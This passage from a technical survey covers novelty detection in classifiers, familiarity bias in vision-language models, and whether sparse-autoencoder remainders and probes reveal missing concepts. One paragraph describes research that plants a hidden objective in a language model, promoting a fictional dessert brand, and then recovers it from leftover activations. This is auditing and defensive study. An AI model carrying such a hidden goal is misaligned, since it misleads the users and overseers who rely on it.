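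Across 14 networks and three sets of new images, a maximum-softmax detector that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of new ones on average. Li and colleagues found the same problem with text when they tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, it accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions.

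### Ensembles, outliers and density models

Engineers often train an *ensemble* of several models and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though new inputs remain just as new. When they tested a method that represents uncertainty about a classifier's last layer, its detection of new inputs got worse as they added training data. This experiment does not fully test separately trained networks, which can also learn different features. Dietterich and Guyer likewise expect only modest gains from an ensemble unless its members differ in their representations.

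*Outlier exposure* adds unrelated images to the training data and rewards the network for giving all labels equal probability on them. Li and colleagues found that it improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers they used. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on changed images of familiar objects, such as noisy or blurred ones, which makes it a poor choice for a robot that has to cross familiar floors under new lighting.

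Another option is to add an "unseen" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) uses photographs of animals. It still treats logits as measures of familiarity but adds a density estimate to detect new environments. Part of its system is also fitted to known novelties, so it too relies on future novelties resembling those.

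Modelling the density of familiar inputs has the same mismatch. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the familiar mean at minus infinity flags the largest values, which gives 0.92. Li and colleagues also found that a cruder density model of ImageNet features detected new images better.

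### Scoring what the classifier discards

Several methods try to measure novelty in the information that the logits ignore. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for parts of the input that the network cannot account for. They use a *B-cos network*, whose computation for any given input x reduces to a single weighted sum, W(x) · x. Training encourages the weights W(x) to line up with the parts of the image that produce the output. Their novelty score is

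1 − cos(angle between W(x) and x),

which is high if much of the image plays no part in the output. They add this to a distance from the two nearest training examples.

The AUROC averaged 0.946 over eight benchmarks, against 0.939 for the best earlier method. The combination missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than distance alone, although Sivaprasad and Fritz chose the thresholds with knowledge of the test anomalies. On manufacturing defects it scored 0.893, while an older method specialised for such defects scored 0.991.

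The method assumes that familiar images contain little that the network cannot account for. A new shadow could raise the score as much as wax. A faint novelty may barely change the score. If W(x) otherwise matched the image perfectly, a gloss one tenth as strong as the rest of the image would raise the score from 0 to only 0.005. Engineers also have to choose the layer at which to measure novelty. Sivaprasad and Fritz used different layers for defects and for new categories.

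Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, work with the features instead of the image. They observe that every feature matters to some class but gets a weight near zero from others. The elephant logit, for example, discards the wing feature that the network needs for birds. COSTARR therefore combines the features F with the products of features and weights that make up the predicted class's logit. It joins the two lists into one vector C and compares it with that class's average vector C̄:

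score = (maximum logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1) × ½ (1 + cos(angle between C and C̄)).

A low score suggests a new input. In the elephant example, C is (4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 0) for an ordinary elephant and (4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 0) for a winged one. If a logit of 8 is rescaled to 1, the ordinary elephant scores 1 and the winged one 0.97. The wings therefore lower the COSTARR score slightly, but the elephant behind the tree scores 0.43 and still looks far more novel.

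Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for three of them on NINCO, a set of new images designed to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes. PostMax, the best earlier method in their comparison, divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector.

| AUROC on NINCO | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
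| Maximum softmax probability | 0.768 | 0.799 | 0.835 |
| PostMax | 0.722 | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| COSTARR | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.907 |

These are substantial gains for a method that needs no retraining. On Hiera-H, though, most of the benefit may come simply from comparing inputs with a class average. In a test that also counted correct classification, the full method scored 0.812 and a version using only the features F scored 0.809.

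CORE, the method of Yang and colleagues, removes the part of z that points along the predicted class's weights and measures the direction of the remainder. This direction tends to be the same for familiar members of a class. Adding this measure to a score based on the logits gave an average AUROC of 0.849, the highest in their comparison, and the best result in three of the five settings.

COSTARR and CORE weaken the claim that these detectors can register only missing features. Both methods still depend on the novelty changing the network's last-layer features more than ordinary variation within a class does. If feature collapse has removed the gloss, neither method can recover it.

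### Broad pretraining

Training on more varied data can give a network features that a narrow task would not. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100. When they also trained the network on the other 80 classes, the maximum logit's AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Images from the new classes still activated fewer features than images from the known ones, so the score still measured familiarity, but with better features. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC rose much less, from 0.540 to 0.588.

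Dietterich gives the example of a Onewheel, an electric board with a single wheel. A broadly trained network may have had no Onewheels in its training data, but it should have the features needed to distinguish one from familiar vehicles.

Detection improves slowly with scale. Li and colleagues tested a maximum-logit detector at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. It accepted 80% of ImageNet-OOD images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest version of DINOv2. Even with that DINOv2 model's features, the oracle's AUROC was below 95%, and the best practical detector did worse.

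Some apparent gains in detection arise because models have already trained on the supposedly new classes. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some of the best models had trained on. Li and colleagues found that AUROC jumped for those models while their accuracy on familiar classes hardly changed.

Broad pretraining therefore relies on the training data having varied in the way that matters, even if nobody labelled that variation. Even if pretraining gives the robot a feature for gloss, that feature would be one among hundreds, and irrelevant differences in the others could mask a change in gloss when a general distance score combines them. An engineer who suspects wax can monitor the gloss feature directly, but this requires knowing what to look for.

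## Do frontier models report what is familiar instead of what is new?

Broad pretraining gives a model features that a narrow network lacks, but the model may still not use them in its answers. Researchers test this by changing one detail of something familiar and asking the model about it. Most of these tests use *vision-language models*, which take an image and a question and reply in words.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair is ordinary, such as a parrot with two legs. The other shows the same scene with a different number of some part, such as a parrot with four legs. An image generator produced both, and people checked every pair. Models must choose how many legs the parrot has from four answers, which always include the true count and the usual one.

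The 16 models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 models with public weights. By default, they had to answer without reasoning first. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are majority votes among 25 people who had passed a screening test, so a single person would probably do somewhat worse, but the images were evidently clear enough to count.

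When the models gave a wrong count for an altered image, it was the usual count about 77% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4%. When the models had to fill in a number themselves, accuracy was 46.8% and the usual count made up 74% of the errors.

Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. If 5% of the images in deployment were altered, the average model's accuracy would be 0.95 × 91.6% + 0.05 × 49.5% = 89.5%. This is only about two points lower than on ordinary images, even though roughly half of the model's answers on altered images would be wrong.

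### What makes the usual answer more likely

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual count for 64–67% of the images with parts removed and 22–36% of those with parts added. This may be because a leg missing from an ordinary photograph is usually just out of sight, so the usual count is normally right. The detectors that Dietterich and Guyer studied have the opposite weakness, since they respond to missing features and can overlook added ones.

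Larger models did better in every family of open models except Gemma 3, where accuracy fell with size. But size alone does not seem to solve the problem. The open model Gemma-4-31B had the best score on altered images, 64.6%, ahead of both closed models.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to make the models look more carefully:

- A warning that some images were digitally altered, with an instruction to count only what was visible, raised average accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.
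- Blurring everything except the counted parts also raised it by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the errors.
- Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the name does not cause them.
- Turning on reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points, but this test covered only four open models and one run of each.

Some reliance on the usual count is reasonable. Suppose that one animal in 1,000 has a fifth leg, and that a model perceives the number of legs correctly 98% of the time but mistakes four for five, or five for four, in the other 2%. If it perceives five legs, the probability that there really are five is

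0.001 × 0.98 / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 4.7%,

so "four" is the better answer. If one animal in ten has a fifth leg, the same calculation gives 84%. A warning about altered images should therefore change most of the wrong answers of a model that perceives this well. The small effect of the actual warning suggests that the models either perceive less well or don't adjust their expectations enough.

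Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured this trade-off in eleven open models. They used images from WHOOPS, a collection of scenes that defy common sense, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They blurred the images or added noise, and fitted the formula

log-odds of the answer that matches the image = a log τ − b π + c.

Here τ is the clarity of the image, equal to 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of radius σ, and π is how strongly the model favors the usual answer when it is given no image. Both a and b were clearly positive in ten of the eleven models. For LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31, so a blur of radius 8 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by (1/65)^0.31, or about 0.27. A strong preference for the usual answer can therefore easily outweigh a faint trace of something new, like a slight gloss on a floor. However, the formula explained only 3–10%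 of the variation in held-out answers, so it can't predict which new details a model will miss.

### Not encoded, or encoded but not used

A model can fail to report a new factor for two reasons. The factor is *not encoded* if the model's representation is the same with and without it, as in feature collapse. It is *encoded but not used* if the representation differs but the answer does not. Fixing a failure to encode the factor requires a better representation, or perhaps another sensor. If the factor is encoded but not used, changing how the model computes its answer may be enough, and a monitor that reads the representation could catch the factor even when the answer omits it.

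A *linear probe* can help to tell these apart. It is a linear classifier fitted to labelled representations, like the oracle that Li and colleagues trained. If the probe can recover the factor, the representation must contain it.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered versions of familiar images, for example with a leg added to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a game board. The models answered every question about the original versions correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. 75.70% of their answers matched the bias the researchers had predicted. The 17.05% average covers seven tasks, including one with yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores about 50%. Without that task, the average is 11.4%.

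The five models scored 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. A linear probe of vision encoders, the parts of such models that turn an image into a representation, reached 95.26% on leg counting, so those encoders had kept the information that the answers lacked. Outsiders can't inspect the five models, so the probes presumably used other models' encoders, and those of the five may differ.

CounterCount provides weaker evidence from *attention*, the weights inside a model that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. In two open models, the counted parts received 35.2% and 19.6% more attention before correct answers than before incorrect ones. This correlation doesn't show that low attention caused the errors, because parts that are hard to see could cause both.

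Alzahrani and colleagues therefore doubled or tripled the attention weight on the counted parts of the image, in selected parts of 14 open models, before the model rescaled all weights to add to 1. In some settings they also blocked attention to the rest of the image. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. The intervention added no information about the image, so the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally, must already have contained some of the evidence. But the gain is small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. They also used hand-drawn boxes around the counted parts, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The models therefore leave some evidence unused, but the experiment doesn't show that this explains most of their errors.

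Vankadaru and DuTell heavily blurred images, then restored only the unexpected object, which covered about a tenth of the pixels. This raised the share of answers that matched the image by 10 to 35 percentage points, while restoring an equal area elsewhere had little effect. They also found that between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers, information about the object reached the place where the model computes its answer. Amplifying the 20 attention components that contributed most to the correct answer corrected at most a third of the failures. The models used the same route when the image agreed with the usual answer, so there was no separate mechanism for conflicts that an engineer could switch off.

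Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BaseRSI*, changed both how one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, encodes images and how it uses that encoding. The unmodified model scored 74.7% on 128 questions from the benchmark of Vo and colleagues. Dividing images into smaller patches, which can preserve detail that the encoder previously lost, raised the score to 78.4%. Building a counting procedure into the weights as well raised it to 91.1%. Most of this model's improvement therefore came from better use of what it already encoded. However, the researchers had developed the procedure on other questions from the same benchmark, so they knew what kind of change to expect.

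### How newer models do

Without any such modification, Zhang and colleagues measured 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna and 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same 128 questions. Both scores are far above the 2025 models' 17.05%, although results on 128 questions are not directly comparable with results on the full benchmark.

The newest closed models do much better on WHOOPS. Vankadaru and DuTell allowed the models little reasoning and found that the answer matched the image in 90.1% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 92.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 95.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. They included only images for which the model gave the usual answer without seeing the image. They also dropped the 10–12% of replies that matched neither the image nor the usual answer. Counting those as failures would lower the scores by roughly ten points.

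Two other benchmarks tested somewhat older models. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and altered images in five domains. GPT-5 counted correctly in only 15.1% of the altered counting images and gave the usual answer in 84.5%. It was correct on 31.5% of the altered medical images and 60.8% of the originals. On industrial images, however, it scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on optical illusions and anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 44% on the anomalies.

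| Test | Model | Score on altered images | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 15.1% | 93.2% on the originals |
| Anomalies, Hou and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 87% for people |
| CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 47.5% | 96.9% on ordinary images |
| 128 questions, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 50.8% | 17.05% for five 2025 models on the full benchmark |
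| The same 128 questions | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.8% | As above |
| WHOOPS, Vankadaru and DuTell | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1% | 64–82% for eleven open models |
| WHOOPS | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0% | As above |
| WHOOPS | Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1% | As above |

The differences between tests are too large for newer models alone to explain. WHOOPS mostly tests whether a model can identify an object, and the unexpected object is often large and obvious. Counting requires the model to find every instance of a part and keep a total, so it can miscount for reasons unrelated to familiarity. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images was 69% when the true count was two and 20% when it was seven or more. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), no model exceeded 60% on counting objects in images, even with reasoning turned on. Its questions came from students who looked for problems that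 chatbots got wrong in October 2025, so the set overstates how often models fail in general.

Reasoning has helped less than one might expect. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on some of their tasks rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. Letting o4-mini crop and enlarge images raised its overall accuracy by only about two percentage points, because it used these tools on just 30% of the questions. When Hou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to think step by step, its overall score stayed at about 55%. These results come from older models, and reasoning may help current ones more.

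### Altered problems in text

Language models can also rely on the familiar form of a problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares famous probability puzzles with disguised versions that mostly keep the same mathematical structure. The models solved nearly all of the famous versions, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise, so the real dependence on familiar wording may be larger.

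Most of these disguised puzzles make an old problem look new, which is the reverse of the parrot with four legs. The study's variant of the Monty Hall problem is closer to the parrot. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the variant, the right answer is to stay, so a model that recalled the famous answer would get it wrong.

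*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) provides evidence against a general tendency to recall old answers. It took public logic puzzles with exactly one solution and removed some clues, which made other solutions valid alongside the original. Models that had memorised the original solutions should have kept giving them. But when two of the four open models tested agreed on a solution, it was the original in only 32–37% of cases, compared with the 42% expected if each model had picked a valid solution at random. Nobody knows whether the puzzles were in the models' training data, so the models may have seen the solutions without relying on them, or may never have seen them.

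### Are altered images a fair test of novelty?

A four-legged parrot is a new combination of familiar things. The model has almost certainly learned features for parrots and legs, and it has seen many four-legged animals. The wax in the robot's training data, by contrast, never varied. Altered images therefore mainly test whether a model uses what it encodes. They are much less useful for testing whether it would encode a variable that was constant in training, where the failure could be more basic.

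It is also unclear how new the combinations are. Nobody outside the laboratories that trained the closed models knows what the training data lacked. Photographs of three-legged dogs are common, and mythology has many animals with extra heads. WHOOPS and Vo and colleagues' images were public before the newest models came out, so those models may have been trained on them, which could account for some of the improvement in their scores.

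Using image generators to make the test images limits the tests further. When Vo and colleagues asked a generator for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also reports many rejected images, which is consistent with generators tending to draw familiar attributes, although some rejections had other causes. Benchmarks that rely on generators can include only changes that a generator can draw, and other models may recognise these more easily than changes that no generator can draw.

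The questions also make the task easier, because "How many legs does this parrot have?" identifies the variable that matters. The robot gets no such hint about wax. A model that miscounts legs when asked about them seems unlikely to mention an extra leg when asked to describe the bird's colour.

True novelty could be easier in one respect, though. A parrot has a usual number of legs, which gives the model a ready wrong answer. An object unlike anything in training may have no usual answer, so the model might rely more on the image. Vo and colleagues came closest to testing this, using grids they had invented. The number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and the models had to count the marks in that cell. They scored 22.44%, and 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern. The models had no prior knowledge of these particular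 grids, so they must have inferred the expected number from the surrounding cells. A new object in a familiar setting could produce the same kind of error, even if the object has no usual answer.

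## Can a language model's internals show that a concept is missing?

If a model's weights are public, engineers can record its activations at every layer and search them for signs of something new, instead of relying on the model's answers. The activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers that are hard to interpret, so researchers often break them down first with a *sparse autoencoder*.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, …, d_m. It writes each activation x as a weighted sum of a few of them plus a remainder r:

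x = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + r.

The strengths z cannot be negative. In a common version, training minimises

‖r‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m).

The first term keeps the remainder small. The second keeps most strengths at zero, which makes each direction more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as a city or an apology. Dictionaries are large; one for the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 directions for activations of 4,096 numbers.

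Suppose a dictionary has only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and ignore λ for now. A new factor points along (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first direction fires at 0.8, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.6), with length 0.6.

| Input | Activation | Strengths | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar factor | (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| New factor | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 and 0 | 0.6 |
| The same factor, in a model with no third axis | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8 and 0 | 0 |
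| New factor between two known directions | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 |

If the model has no third axis, there is no remainder, and the new factor looks like a weak instance of the familiar one. This is feature collapse, and no monitor that reads only these activations can detect it. A remainder shows that the model has encoded something the dictionary lacks, but there may be no remainder if the model also lacks the concept.

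The last row is a different problem because a dictionary with sixteen times as many directions as dimensions can often approximate a new direction by combining old ones. The new direction then appears as an unusual combination of strengths among the old ones, and the remainder stays small.

### Remainders on familiar text

Familiar inputs also leave a remainder. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for the familiar activation (1, 0, 0) is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 unexplained.

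*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied remainders on ordinary text in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the activation predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the remainder's squared length. Large dictionaries did badly on mostly the same passages as small ones. Directions that a bigger dictionary would learn seemed to account for only part of the remainder, and another part hardly shrank as dictionaries grew. A large remainder may therefore just mean that the text is of a kind dictionaries always reconstruct poorly.

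### Has the remainder flagged anything new?

The evidence is limited, and no published test seems to have shown that the remainder alone is enough to detect new factors in a large language model's inputs.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, came closest. They trained a small language model, with 25 million parameters, on simple stories that contained no typos, so typos really were new to it. They then scored each activation by

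‖r‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median squared remainder in training and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which direction i fires. With natural logarithms, a direction that fires on 1% of examples adds 4.6 per unit of strength, and one that fires on half of them adds nothing. The score can therefore rise even when the dictionary reconstructs the activation well.

Typos in half the words raised the average score by about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training data. Because the score adds the two terms, these averages do not show how much the remainder contributed. The number of different directions that fired rose by nearly 30% when every word had a typo.

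For Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence is that the number of active directions also rose with typos. Typos in 5% of words lowered the model's accuracy on exam questions from 66.7% to 51.0%. But a model trained on internet text has seen many typos, so this does not test a factor absent from training.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, used the remainder to look for changes in a model. They gave one language model a hidden objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and trained a shared dictionary on four others. They used that dictionary to reconstruct the first model's activations, then trained a second dictionary on what was left over. In all six runs, on two models of about 7 billion parameters, the top-ranked direction in the second dictionary matched the planted objective. The remainder can therefore contain something specific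 and identifiable in a fairly large model. However, the model had learned to represent the objective through extra training, which it would not have had for a new factor in the input.

Other detectors use the dictionary's strengths and ignore the remainder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared each image's strengths with the average for the predicted class, at several layers of an image classifier. On one network, the AUROC averaged 0.924 over eight sets of new images, against 0.894 for the best alternative. On another, the difference was only 0.003 (0.896 against 0.893). *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) describes medical images that a classifier labelled confidently even though the directions typical of that label were barely active. Both methods test for a lack of familiar features, much like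 the maximum logit.

Using only the strengths can also discard information. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier scored 0.998 out of 1 at recognising image classes from the original representation. The best combination of dictionary features scored 0.897, although the two methods used labels differently.

### Directions for known and unknown names

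Dictionaries have been more useful for a narrower question, whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every direction in the dictionary, they calculated

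(share of known names on which it fires) − (share of unknown names on which it fires),

and looked for directions with a large difference, positive or negative, for all four kinds of name. The best ones were in the middle layers. One fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then changed the activations while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one case the model invented facts about a player who does not exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the weights made refusals much less common. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes to the activations were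 large, about twice the length of the original activation.

A model can probably learn such a direction because its training text contains both famous and obscure names, so familiarity varies across examples. The robot's training data had no such variation in wax. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this ability may be specific to recalling facts, so a direction for unfamiliar names does not imply one for unfamiliar things in general.

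### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features like these interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, features that lead the model to reply that it can't answer are active by default, but a familiar name activates "known answer" features that suppress them. The model therefore answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

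A model can invent an answer when a name is only half familiar. Suppose the refusal signal starts at 10 and the model declines to answer whenever the signal stays above 4. An unknown name subtracts nothing, and a famous one subtracts 10. A name the model has seen often enough to subtract 7 leaves the signal at 3, so the model answers even if it never learned the fact in question.

Similarly, when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

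The mechanism has the same weakness as the detector that accepts an elephant with wings. All the familiar features of Karpathy's name are present even when the model cannot identify the right paper.

The account is also incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer questions about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

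### Do other models work this way?

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small independent replication, used the version of Gemma 2 without chat training. It took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt at double strength. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, which made it the top answer. At five times strength, the output broke down.

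Other results did not match. This version had no default refusal, as expected if refusals come from chat training. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing as many random features lowered it about as much. The 106 features shared by three famous names and absent for unknown ones mattered even less than random features. Recognition may be spread over thousands of features in this model, or the method may have split it up.

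Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones. In the largest model from each of four families, a linear probe applied before the model generated any text separated real from invented names with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Some of this separation may come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters reached 0.79.

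Using an earlier set of athletes' names, Brzezinka also changed the activations of Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Pushing well-known names towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing obscure and invented names towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. The other three models never declined in 1,600 answers each, though their activations also separated real from invented names. They were wrong about 84%, 92% and 98% of the names in the test, a quarter of which were invented. Evidently, a familiarity signal leads to refusals only if something in the model uses it.

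Refusals can also depend on cues other than familiarity. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, some about obscure older facts and some about events after its training data ended. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model got two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong and never declined to answer one. Kazei found a direction that triggers the opening words of a refusal, but no single dictionary feature that marks an invented answer. This model seems to attempt an answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default.

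Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the balance between answering and declining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model writes its first word, they computed

margin = highest logit of any word that starts an answer − highest logit of any word that starts a refusal.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% to 41% across models. Parts of earlier layers pushed towards answering, and parts of later layers pushed back, often too weakly. As in CounterCount's attention experiment, the models had encoded evidence that they did not fully use when answering. A small classifier using these parts' activity made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin.

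Many of these questions were unanswerable because a passage left out a fact or because nobody knows the answer. The concepts in them could still be familiar to the model, so the results are only indirect evidence of what happens when a concept is missing.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Brzezinka's probe and the classifier from Nguyen and colleagues both learned from labelled examples. If something new appears in deployment, it is unlike the probe's training data as well as the model's.

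Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict which of a model's answers are unreliable. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated least reliable and checking the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the probe's ratings led them to discard the worst answers first, and a score of 0 means the ratings worked no better than discarding at random. The table compares a simple probe of a middle layer with the probability the model assigns to its own answer, a measure that needs no training.

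| Source of the probe's training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, including some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| No probe, only the answer's probability | 0.57 | 0.64 |

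These scores are for short answers. Only one method tested on unfamiliar data beat the answer's probability, and only on Llama under the mildest shift, where it scored 0.59 against 0.57. With long answers, the simple probe fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less on both models, but the answer's probability was no better than guessing. The size of the drop also depends on the measure of answer quality. When another language model judged Llama's short answers, the probe kept between 46% and 81% of its original score.

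Dictionary features do not reliably show that a concept is missing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used questions about short passages to look for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. On similar questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Both also worked on equations with an undefined variable. On questions about celebrities, some of whom were invented, the linear probe did badly, but a few dictionary features did well. The features transferred poorly to yes/no questions. The dictionary contained better features for those questions, but a search that used only the original passages did not find them.

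Some probes still work under milder changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports that a probe for mistakes in tracking which item belongs to whom kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of distractions changed. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes that predict faulty code stayed well above chance on a different set of programming problems. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

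A probe's lower score does not by itself mean that the model has stopped encoding something. In an example from *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the share of a quantity's variation that a probe could explain fell from 64% to 40% on shifted data. Either the model represented the quantity less well or the new data contained less information about it. Stacey and colleagues could partly settle the question for their probes by training new ones on each dataset. The new probes worked well, so the information was still present, but its relation to the activations had changed. Retraining requires labelled answers from the new data, which engineers do not have when something new first appears.

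## What can be guaranteed by declining to answer?

Stacey and colleagues scored their probes by how much a model's answers improved after they discarded the least reliable ones. A system that withholds answers in this way is a *selective classifier*. It consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it answers, and it abstains on all others. Engineers want few errors and high *coverage*, the share of inputs that get an answer.

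The idea of abstaining dates back to work on character recognition in the 1950s. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that research has mostly assumed that test data resemble training data. Without this assumption, a system that abstains only when its confidence is low can fail badly, because any error it makes confidently can be rare in training and common in deployment. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues trained SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain, on eight lower-case letters. Its error rate was 0.8% when half of the new data were capitals, but 77% when an adversary instead added 3,000 near-copies of each of eight misread letters.

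### The PQ guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner see unlabelled deployment data before it chooses S. In their framework, *PQ learning*, labelled training inputs come from a distribution P and unlabelled deployment inputs from any distribution Q. They assume that one unknown rule f gives the correct label for every input from either distribution, and that f belongs to a known set of rules C. The second assumption is called *realisability*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must achieve

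rejection_P + error_Q ≤ ε.

Here rejection_P is the probability of abstaining on an input from P, and error_Q is the probability of answering an input from Q incorrectly. An abstention does not count as an error.

It may seem odd to limit abstentions on the old data instead of the new. But Q might contain nothing except unpredictable inputs, so no method can promise to answer often on Q. The framework does imply a weaker limit:

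rejection_Q ≤ rejection_P + TV(P, Q).

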